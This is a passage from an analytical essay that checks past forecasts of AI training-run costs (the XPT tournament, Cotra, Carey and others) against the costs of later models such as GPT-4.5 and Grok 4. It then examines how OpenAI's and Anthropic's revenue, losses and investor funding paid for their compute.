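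The forecasts were supposed to count unreleased models, so secrecy should have pushed them up. Cotra had guessed that the largest unreleased run in 2020 was already two to eight times bigger than the largest published one. Hadshar suggests that if the superforecasters were thinking only of published models, correcting for this would bring their forecast closer to Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million for 2025, though still far below her main one. But the tournament report lists the possibility of secret experiments among the arguments for *lower* forecasts. The participants who made this argument may have missed that unreleased models counted.

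### How one forecast fed another

One team predicted that training costs in 2024 would be similar to those in 2022. It cited Carey's 2018 post as evidence, noting that the growth trend could last only 5 or 6 years from 2018, by which time an experiment would cost $200 billion, more than the total budgets of even the biggest companies.

Carey's argument doesn't support this. His $200 billion ceiling was for the US government, and it is more than 5,000 times the superforecasters' median for 2024. A hundredfold increase from $10 million would have brought costs to $1 billion, still far below his limit.

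The team even had evidence that the trend was over. It calculated that an experiment in 2021 would have needed to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Since the trend had already broken, the date when it would have become unaffordable no longer mattered to a forecast. Forecasters needed to estimate how fast costs would grow from their new, much lower level, and they couldn't get that from an upper bound on the old trend.

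Carey's post was one of the few public analyses of who could pay for AI experiments, and its conclusion that growth couldn't last sounds like a reason to forecast less growth. Forecasters who use an earlier forecast need to check which quantity its limit applies to.

### The reasons for high forecasts

The rationales also gave reasons to expect more spending. One team pointed to "strong competition between players with deep pockets", and another wrote that companies were only beginning to make money from advanced AI and would spend more as it created more value. Others imagined an international project like the Large Hadron Collider, a contest between the United States and China, or explosive economic growth driven by AI that could pay for almost anything.

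The first two arguments describe a commercial boom fairly well, but they had little effect on the forecasts. The team that expected more money to follow new value had a median of just $25 million for 2024, below the overall superforecaster median. The team that mentioned deep pockets also thought easy money might be over. The discussion format therefore worked to the extent that participants considered a commercial boom, but they treated it as a possibility in an unusual future rather than the most likely course of the next few years.

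### Were the forecasts ridiculous in 2022?

Hadshar compared the forecasts with Cotra's, then wrote a second post on which she found more plausible. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had reviewed the comparison, wrote that he was baffled by how bad the spending forecasts were. He asked whether the participants had any idea what GPT-4 had cost or had heard about Microsoft's investments in OpenAI. Another commenter pointed out that the forecasts predated ChatGPT, Microsoft's largest investment and any serious information about GPT-4, and called them "still low, but not ridiculous".

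Kokotajlo conceded part of this but pointed out that Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as compute. By his calculation, even the most aggressive superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2032 to cost only $140 million, about a quarter of the value of the compute in Microsoft's investment.

He later corrected the $140 million. He had calculated it by applying the average growth rate for the whole period to 2050 to the $70 million for 2024, although the forecasters expected faster growth at the start. Their high-end figure for 2030 was $250 million, about half of Microsoft's contribution rather than a quarter. The high-end figures were medians of the forecasters' individual 95th percentiles, so some forecasters must have gone higher. Kokotajlo still thought that $250 million was too low, and that the median of $100 million for 2030 was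 not far above what someone had already spent by the time of the tournament.

The comparison with Microsoft isn't quite fair to the forecasters, because OpenAI could spread $500 million of compute over several years and many experiments. But it shows that one investor was willing to put a very large sum behind one laboratory three years before the tournament, and before GPT-3 had shown what a larger model could do. The reply to Kokotajlo is a good defence of the 2024 median, which was low mainly because nobody outside OpenAI could see GPT-4, but a weak defence of $100 million in 2030. That figure could be right only if companies accepted very slow growth for most of the decade, and the participants had public evidence against this.

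### The 2025 accuracy study

In September 2025 the organisers published a study of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

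Both groups underestimated AI progress, though. The study found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent, to the scores that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests) and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. For the Olympiad alone, the probabilities were 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

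The same people were too optimistic about carbon capture, so their forecasts for AI didn't reflect a general pessimism about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were further off, so their better results on AI don't show that they were better forecasters in general. They may just have been more optimistic about new technology.

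The summary gives no result for question 46. It lists AI benchmarks and "other AI progress indicators" among the subjects of the 38 resolved questions, but it's unclear whether the 2024 part of question 46 was one of them. The study's scores therefore can't be used to judge the spending forecasts.

It found that individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

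Spending on training can change quickly, and a forecast for question 46 that extends the trend depends on which years are used. Spending was flat over the few years the teams had in mind, and extending that trend gives about $10 million at the end of 2024. If spending instead grew from $10 million in October 2022 at the 34 to 91 percent a year that Epoch's model assumed, it would reach $19 million to $41 million by the end of 2024, a range that includes the superforecasters' median. By the end of 2030, it would reach roughly $110 million to $2 billion, and the superforecasters' figure of about $100 million falls just below that range.

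## How far off were the forecasts?

The most expensive training run with a detailed public estimate is Grok 4's, at about $490 million. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected about $100 million by 2030, which was far too low. Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025, about twice the Grok 4 estimate. Carey had thought a company could pay up to $20 billion, a limit nobody has yet tested.

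### What the largest runs cost

The best history of training costs comes from Cottier and colleagues, who studied 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They found that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. On this measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, cost $30 million. They put GPT-3's hardware cost over its whole development at $4 million, so its final run probably cost $1 million to $3 million.

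Other measures give higher figures. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the answer to *What will the most expensive AI training run be* for 2023 was $178 million, more than four times the amortised cost of GPT-4. This figure is probably closer to a rental price, but rental prices were only about twice amortised costs on average, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap. The final median forecast from the site's users was $127.7 million, which was somewhat low but much closer than any forecast in the XPT.

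OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 and released it in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. The cost would range from $130 million with every input at its low end to $1.2 billion with every input at its high end.

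Epoch AI calculated the cost of training Grok 4 in two ways. It first multiplied 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2. It then added the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity, which at Epoch's prices comes to between $25 million and $62 million. Both methods gave $490 million, so the choice between rental and amortised cost makes no difference for Grok 4. The number of chip-hours is much less certain, because Epoch had to infer it from vague public statements by xAI.

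The record has not moved much since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which would put it near $400 million in 2023 dollars. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have raised it about eighteenfold. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 as the largest known run by compute, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. However, the database only has costs for models that Epoch can estimate, and some of the leading models of 2026 may well have cost more, so half a billion dollars is best treated as a lower bound.

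Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other figures, since compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year while the chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. But the increase from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to $490 million for Grok 4, both at rental prices, works out to only about 2.5-fold a year.

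Some people inside the industry guessed too high. Cottier and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. If GPT-4.5 was the largest run of 2024, his forecast was about 2.5 times too high. Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

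### What the hardware cost

Capital cost, the cost of buying the hardware, is much higher than amortised cost, at $800 million for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues found that it had also grown slightly faster for leading models, at 2.5-fold a year. This is a little surprising, because training runs have been getting longer by about 1.2-fold a year, and a longer run raises amortised cost without requiring more chips. Capital cost should therefore have grown only about twofold a year. Cottier and colleagues attribute the difference to having different models in the two samples, which shows how rough these rates are.

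Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the growth in capital cost closer to threefold a year and says that developers were then building clusters costing on the order of $10 billion. In 2026 the largest sites cost well over that. A data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capital cost of $35 billion and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building. At the same price, the cluster for GPT-4.5 would have cost $2 billion to $5 billion.

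A single developer can now get access to a $35 billion site, though that figure is the capital cost of a training run only if someone uses the whole site for one. Epoch's middle scenario and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) both put the cost of the leading machine in 2030 at $200 billion if the trend continues. The paper also projects that the machine would contain two million chips and draw 9 gigawatts of power. Carey thought only the US government could spend that much money, but companies have a growing share of these machines, and governments and universities have a shrinking one.

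### The scorecard

The forecasts that OpenAI's trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months would end held up well. The compute used in the largest training runs barely grew in the two years before 2020 and has doubled only about every five months since. If compute had kept doubling at the earlier rate after AlphaGo Zero, Grok 4 would have used more than 50,000 times as much as it did.

*On AI and Compute*, a forum post that built on Carey's analysis, estimated that companies the size of Google and Amazon could keep up with the trend for at most about 2.5 more years, and might stop sooner if they tried to hold their research budgets fairly constant. The post was right about the trend, but research budgets turned out to be a poor predictor of what companies would spend.

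In the table, "ratio" is the actual figure divided by the forecast, so a number above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend** | | | |
| Brockman, 2018 | OpenAI's trend lasts five more years | broke by 2020 | wrong |
| Carey, 2018 | it ends within 3.5 to 10 years | broke by 2020 | right |
| *On AI and Compute* | companies can keep up for at most about 2.5 more years | broke by 2020 | right |
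| Pesenti, July 2019 | compute grows less than tenfold a year | about fivefold a year | right |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | it ends by early 2025, if it hasn't already | broke by 2020 | right |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | a six-month doubling lasts about 8 more years or longer | 5.2-month doubling | right so far |
| **Spending on one run** | | | |
| Pesenti, December 2019 | never reaches $100 million | $490 million in 2025 | at least 4.9 |
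| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion by 2025 | $490 million | 0.5 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by end of 2024 | about $390 million | 11 |
| XPT experts, 2022 | $60 million by end of 2024 | about $390 million | 6.5 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | about $100 million by 2030 | $490 million in 2025 | at least 4.9 |
| XPT experts, 2022 | about $180 million by 2030 | $490 million in 2025 | at least 2.7 |
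| **Spending ceilings** | | | |
| Carey, 2018 | a company can pay at most $20 billion | $490 million | 0.02, not reached |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | $13 billion is improbable soon | $490 million | 0.04, not reached |

The ratios for 2024 depend on GPT-4.5, which counts because the XPT question included unreleased models, and on rental prices. Halving the estimate to approximate an amortised cost would lower the superforecasters' ratio to between 5 and 6 and the experts' to about 3. Even if all of Epoch's assumptions about GPT-4.5 were at their low end, the training run would have cost nearly four times the superforecasters' median and almost twice the $70 million at the top of their typical 90 percent range.

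The forecasts for 2030 don't have this problem, because Grok 4's cost is the same either way. They have already proved too low, with more than four years to go. Grok 4 even cost more than the roughly $300 million that the superforecasters' growth rate implies for 2050.

Epoch's 2022 projection implied nearly the right level of spending, although Epoch didn't forecast spending itself. In its most likely scenario, compute doubled every six months and the price of compute fell tenfold in 12 years, so the cost of the largest run grew about 3.3-fold a year. Starting from $10 million in 2022, that gives $360 million to $650 million by mid-2025, depending on when in 2022 the growth starts. Several XPT teams also started from about $10 million. A forecaster could therefore have used the XPT's outdated figure and still come close to the right answer by assuming that spending would grow as it had for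 most of the previous decade.

### How close Cotra came

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, based his February 2026 verdict on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox graded a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Cotra's approach to include the effects of AI speeding up its own development. Crox compared the model's assumptions with figures from Epoch, and Alexander applied most of the same criticisms to Cotra. Some of Epoch's figures covered what had happened between 2020 and 2025, but others were projections based on companies' plans, so the forecasts were only partly tested against outcomes.

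Cotra and Davidson expected "effective compute", the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but on Epoch's numbers it grew 10.7-fold a year. Compute itself grew 3.6-fold and efficiency grew threefold. The forecasts had efficiency growing only 1.3-fold a year, which implies about 2.8-fold growth in compute.

Compounded over five years, growth of 2.8-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold leaves a forecast too low by a factor of 3 to 4, whereas growth of 1.3-fold instead of threefold leaves it too low by a factor of about 65. Much of the smaller error probably comes from longer training runs, which neither model allowed for, rather than from spending. If runs lengthened by 1.2-fold a year, as a figure cited by Cottier and colleagues suggests, that alone would explain most of the shortfall in compute. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's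 model, its date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. To get a date of about 2030, he also had to lower the estimate of the compute that such AI would need, arguing that existing systems could already do a small share of AI research.

Alexander is right that spending wasn't Cotra's main mistake. Her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice the cost of the largest known training run. Hadshar's comparison also gives a conservative figure of $300 million, which was closer to the outcome. To reach $1 billion by 2025, costs would have had to grow about 2.9-fold a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020, compared with the 2.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

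Her forecast has been too high so far, but it may soon be too low. She expected spending to grow only about 1.4-fold a year after 2025, reaching $100 billion in 2040. If the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it will pass her forecast around the end of 2026 and reach about $39 billion in mid-2030, when her forecast is about $5 billion. No run with a public estimate had cost $1 billion by July 2026, so costs don't appear to have passed her forecast yet.

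Alexander also credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. That is a bit generous, since a forecast of $1 billion for one training run is little help in predicting how many data centres companies will build to serve customers.

### Running Carey's formula again

Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew more slowly than in Carey's formula. At their rate, a tenfold rise takes 2.6 years instead of a little over a year. Starting from Carey's $10 million in mid-2018, the largest training run would cost $20 billion in early 2027 and $200 billion in late 2029.

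This path is already too high, since it implies a run costing $4.6 billion in mid-2025, more than nine times the cost of Grok 4. Carey's $10 million included preliminary experiments, AlphaGo Zero was unusually expensive for its time, and spending on the largest runs then barely grew for about three years. It makes more sense to start again from Grok 4.

| Start | Growth in cost | Reaches $20 billion | Reaches $200 billion | Delay from a ceiling ten times higher |
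|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, mid-2018 | Carey's rate, corrected | 2022 | 2023 | 1.1–1.3 years |
| $10 million, mid-2018 | 2.4-fold a year | early 2027 | late 2029 | 2.6 years |
| $490 million, mid-2025 | 2.4-fold a year | late 2029 | mid-2032 | 2.6 years |
| $490 million, mid-2025 | 3.5-fold a year | mid-2028 | early 2030 | 1.8 years |

The last column shows how much more the ceiling matters when growth is slower. A ceiling ten times too low makes the date about a year too early at Carey's rate, but more than two and a half years too early at 2.4-fold a year. At 11 percent a year, the fastest growth in the superforecasters' range, it would make the date 22 years too early.

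Ceilings could become much more important after 2030. In Epoch's middle scenario, limits on power and chips hold growth in investment in the largest cluster to 20 percent a year from then on, and at that rate a tenfold rise takes more than 12 years. In its pessimistic scenario, AI progress disappoints and investment levels off after developers finish the clusters they have already started, yet the largest cluster of 2030 still costs $30 billion. That is a capital cost, so it isn't directly comparable with Carey's ceiling for an experiment.

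### One run and total spending

Total investment in AI has far outgrown $20 billion, which can happen without any single training run costing that much. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that pace Anthropic, which didn't exist when Carey wrote, spends nearly twice his $20 billion ceiling every year. That figure excludes the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies.

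Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of the models it released. OpenAI evidently had the money to make GPT-4.5 several times larger.

Developers had reasons to hold back. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and costly training run. Grok 4 illustrates the risk. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

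Pesenti and the XPT participants underestimated the cost of a single run, which is what they were forecasting. No known run has come near the limits in Carey's paper or in Lohn and Musser's, so neither paper was wrong about that cost. Total investment and the capital cost of the largest sites did exceed those limits, but neither paper forecast them. The mistake was to treat a limit on one experiment as a sign that AI budgets were close to their peak, and Lohn and Musser's own policy advice leaned toward that reading.

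## How much of the money came from ChatGPT and its paying users?

Customers paid for only part of the AI industry's computing before 2026. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue equal to about 62 percent of its compute bill that year. Investors made up the difference, largely because revenue was growing fast. Consumers, mostly ChatGPT subscribers, supplied nearly half of the two companies' revenue in 2025, but businesses supplied most of it in 2026.

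### How ChatGPT's users came to pay

ChatGPT was free when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it passed one million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI itself later reported weekly users, with 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. Someone who uses ChatGPT once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts, so the two figures of 100 million don't mean that growth stopped during 2023.

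OpenAI started charging for ChatGPT in February 2023, when it introduced ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month. It began selling developers access to ChatGPT's model in March and launched a business version, ChatGPT Enterprise, in August. The price of Plus hasn't changed since launch, as 张 (2026) notes in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*. OpenAI has added a plan at $8 and others at $100 to $200, but most paying users are still on Plus, so consumer revenue grows mainly when more people subscribe. In February 2026 OpenAI also began showing advertisements, which by August were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

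Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, about a week before OpenAI introduced its paid subscription, ChatGPT Plus. ChatGPT's early popularity may have influenced the deal, but it had no subscription revenue yet. Microsoft was investing based on what it thought OpenAI might earn later.

### Revenue and run rates

Press reports often confuse annual revenue, which is what a company earned over a year, with annualised run rate, which scales one month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate at the end of a year can be twice that year's revenue. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, but Anthropic earned only $4.6 billion that year. Your AI Reference (2026) even gives $10 billion as Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025.

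Run rates are also easy to present selectively. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, avoided them because companies publish them for some months and not others. According to Landymore, OpenAI reported a run rate of about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Its actual third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), equivalent to $40 billion a year.

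The best figures for Anthropic come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them.

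| | Revenue | Compute bill | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| 2022 (projected) | under $0.03 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion, net |
| 2023 | under $2 billion | unknown | unknown |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | about $6 billion | about $5 billion, net |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $13–17 billion | $20.9 billion, operating |
| January to September 2026 | about $22 billion | unknown | over $30 billion, operating |
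| **Anthropic** | | | |
| 2022 | no public product | unknown | unknown |
| 2023 | under $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | unknown |
| 2024 | about $0.4 billion | unknown | unknown |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $7.4 billion | over $8 billion, operating |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | $1.3 billion, operating |

The early figures are rough. OpenAI's 2022 figures are projections from company documents that reached the press in January 2023. The table's 2023 figures are upper limits based on run rates of about $2 billion for OpenAI at the end of the year and $87 million for Anthropic in January 2024. Anthropic's 2024 revenue is calculated from the twelvefold increase in 2025 that Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

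The figures for OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 2025 come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its spending on compute is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending about $6 billion a year on compute in mid-2024 and $13 billion a year in mid-2025. The leaked accounts suggest a higher figure for 2025, because close to half of the $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may not have been for compute, but OpenAI also rented compute from other suppliers.

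Operating losses are more useful here than net losses, which can include large accounting charges. Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, but Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of it to one such charge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 arose because investors thought the company was worth more, which raised the value of notes they could convert into shares. For OpenAI's net loss in 2025, Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives $38.5 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors gives $60.4 billion. The two sources agree on OpenAI's costs, and the operating loss follows from those.

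OpenAI's quarterly losses for 2026 also vary by source. 张 gives operating losses of $9.3 billion and $12.3 billion for the first two quarters. Landymore gives $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third, probably adjusted to exclude some expenses.

### Did users pay for the chips?

Anthropic's figures for 2025 are complete enough to test the simple story that users paid for the chips.

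1. Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.
2. Its revenue in those months was $2.55 billion. It earned $4.59 billion in the whole year, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter.
3. In the fourth quarter it earned between 67 and 69 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. (Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives both figures.) Its compute bill for the quarter was therefore about $3 billion.
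4. The bill for the year comes to about $7.4 billion, and $4.59 billion is 62 percent of that.

This is a generous test, because it leaves nothing for salaries or anything else. Anthropic's operating loss was more than $8 billion, so its total costs were at least $12.6 billion and its revenue covered at most 36 percent of them. OpenAI's revenue covered 38 percent of its costs in the same year. The two companies had very different customers, but investors had to cover more than three fifths of the costs at both. (Some of those costs were probably pay in company shares, which uses up no cash.)

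The simple story became much more accurate in 2026, at least for Anthropic. Its revenue per dollar of compute was $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached $2.08, and Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million. The ratio fell to $1.72 in the third quarter because Anthropic rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs far more than compute under long contracts. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, although this also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

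OpenAI's customers were still paying for only part of its computing. By 张's figures, OpenAI had $2.2 billion of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers in the first quarter of 2026, and it spent $8.6 billion on research and development. *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027.

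Even at Anthropic, current revenue is small compared with what the company has promised to pay. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of that falls due between October 2026 and September 2027, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). If revenue stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2026, it would total $67.8 billion over those twelve months, slightly less than the amount due. By the end of 2030, it would total about $288 billion, while about $447.5 billion in commitments would fall due.

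Anthropic could avoid about $213.8 billion of the total, which either depends on conditions such as regulatory approval or comes with a right to cancel before the arrangement begins. But Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of a group of contracts worth $630 billion. The company has committed to paying for computers with money it expects from future customers.

### From revenue to investment

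Customers' payments affected investment mostly by changing what investors expected. When revenue grows quickly, investors expect more of it later and pay more for the company's shares, so the company can raise a large sum by selling a small stake. Compute suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that has that money. The additional compute then lets the company serve more customers, which increases revenue again.

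Anthropic's funding round of May 2026 shows how large this effect can be. The company sold $65 billion of shares at a valuation of $965 billion, or about 6.7 percent of the company. Its revenue that quarter was running at $46 billion a year, so investors valued it at about 21 times yearly revenue. At that multiple, another $1 billion of yearly revenue would have added about $21 billion to the valuation, and selling the same 6.7 percent would have raised an additional $1.4 billion. A dollar of new yearly revenue could therefore help a company raise more than a dollar from investors, in addition to the dollar itself.

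| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Quarterly revenue × 4 | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | unknown | unknown |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | $5.5 billion | 33 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | $19 billion | 20 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | $23 billion | 37 |
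| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (public share sale) | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

The revenue is for the quarter in which the deal took place, except in the last row, which uses the third quarter of 2026. The headline amounts also didn't always arrive at once. OpenAI received only $10 billion of its $40 billion in March 2025, and of the $30 billion due by the end of the year, $20 billion depended on the company restructuring itself, according to Heninger and Kidd. (They list Anthropic's September round at $17 billion, but Anthropic announced $13 billion.)

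Anthropic's valuation rose almost fourfold between February and November 2026, while its quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold. Sales growth can therefore explain most of the increase, without investors valuing each dollar of sales more highly. But investors in February couldn't have known what Anthropic would earn that quarter. They paid about 42 times its run rate at the end of 2025, which makes sense only if they expected very fast growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* similarly describes the May valuation as a premium that assumes "continued hypergrowth".

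Anthropic's revenue also grew faster than the company had planned. Heninger and Kidd record that its main projection for 2027 was $12 billion, and that it said revenue "could reach as high as" $34.5 billion. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. An investor who took the high projection seriously in 2025 would have had good reason to pay more a year later. OpenAI's projection for 2025 was closer. It projected $12.7 billion and earned $13.1 billion.

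Anthropic still holds most of the equity it has raised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion on hand, so the company had used a net $10 billion or so of investors' money. By the end of September, it had earned about $38 billion from customers. Equity covered the losses of the early years, when revenue was far below the compute bill, but since then it has mainly backed the long contracts. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line. That was before the public share sale, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as the largest ever.

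The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. That is more than Microsoft or Alphabet was worth when Cotra based her 2020 ceiling on their cash and market value. Someone using her method in 2022 would therefore have based the ceiling on the wrong companies' finances.

OpenAI depends on new equity more directly. At the reported rate of $45 billion a year, the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 would last less than three years. Raising money has since become harder. 吕 reports that OpenAI cut the target for its next round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors were worried about how long the spending on compute would take to pay off, and technology shares had fallen. The indirect route can work in reverse, since a company with disappointing revenue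 finds it harder to raise equity just when it needs more. Borrowing adds further risks.

Investors reduce these risks by funding growth in stages. Epoch AI argues that they invest some money, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to continue, because a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if the returns were poor. When Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers didn't take the figure seriously, but they have since supplied hundreds of billions, one round at a time. This also helps explain why a forecaster in 2022 wouldn't have found anyone prepared to commit such sums.

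Epoch AI used the same reasoning to predict in 2025 that growth in compute would slow. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors would have to wait longer between stages. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year at the time. Anthropic's spending shows no slowdown so far. Its compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times its bill for the same months of 2025. Heninger and Kidd also worried about the supply of capital, and calculated that the leading developers could exhaust US venture capital by mid-2027. They noted that developers were already turning to debt and government investment funds. Anthropic has since also turned to the stock market, which is a much larger pool of money.

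### Consumers and businesses

Consumer subscriptions made up about 60 percent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, by 张's estimate. If the share was the same in 2025, consumers paid OpenAI about $7.8 billion that year, less than a quarter of what the company spent. That revenue is equivalent to 33 million people paying $20 a month all year, or about one in 25 of the weekly users that OpenAI reported in October.

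InterCapital says businesses supply about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue. In 2025 Anthropic earned $3.8 billion from customers who pay by usage and $0.8 billion from subscriptions. 华尔街见闻 notes that the subscriptions include business plans, so individuals must account for less than a fifth of the total. Anthropic didn't tell investors how many daily or monthly users or paying subscribers it has. It counts the computing for free users as a marketing expense.

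By a rough estimate from these figures, consumers supplied a little under half of the two companies' combined revenue in 2025 and about 30 percent in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's president said in November that businesses now supply most of its revenue, so the 2026 estimate is based on the assumption that its consumer share fell to half in the third quarter. Both estimates leave out Google, Microsoft and every other company that sells AI.

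Coding tools were a large part of the shift. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, which writes and tests software with little supervision, to the public. By February 2026, Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year, according to Anthropic (2026). A year after ChatGPT appeared, all of OpenAI's products together had a run rate of about $2 billion. Coding's share is probably larger than Claude Code's alone, because other companies also pay Anthropic to use its models in their own coding tools.

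Someone asking a chatbot questions uses far less compute than an automated programmer working for hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that business users of Claude who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The heaviest 5 percent of Claude Code users cost about 20 times as much, or nearly $1,500 a month, which is about the price of 75 ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. Businesses will pay this if they think the work is worth more, but few individuals would.

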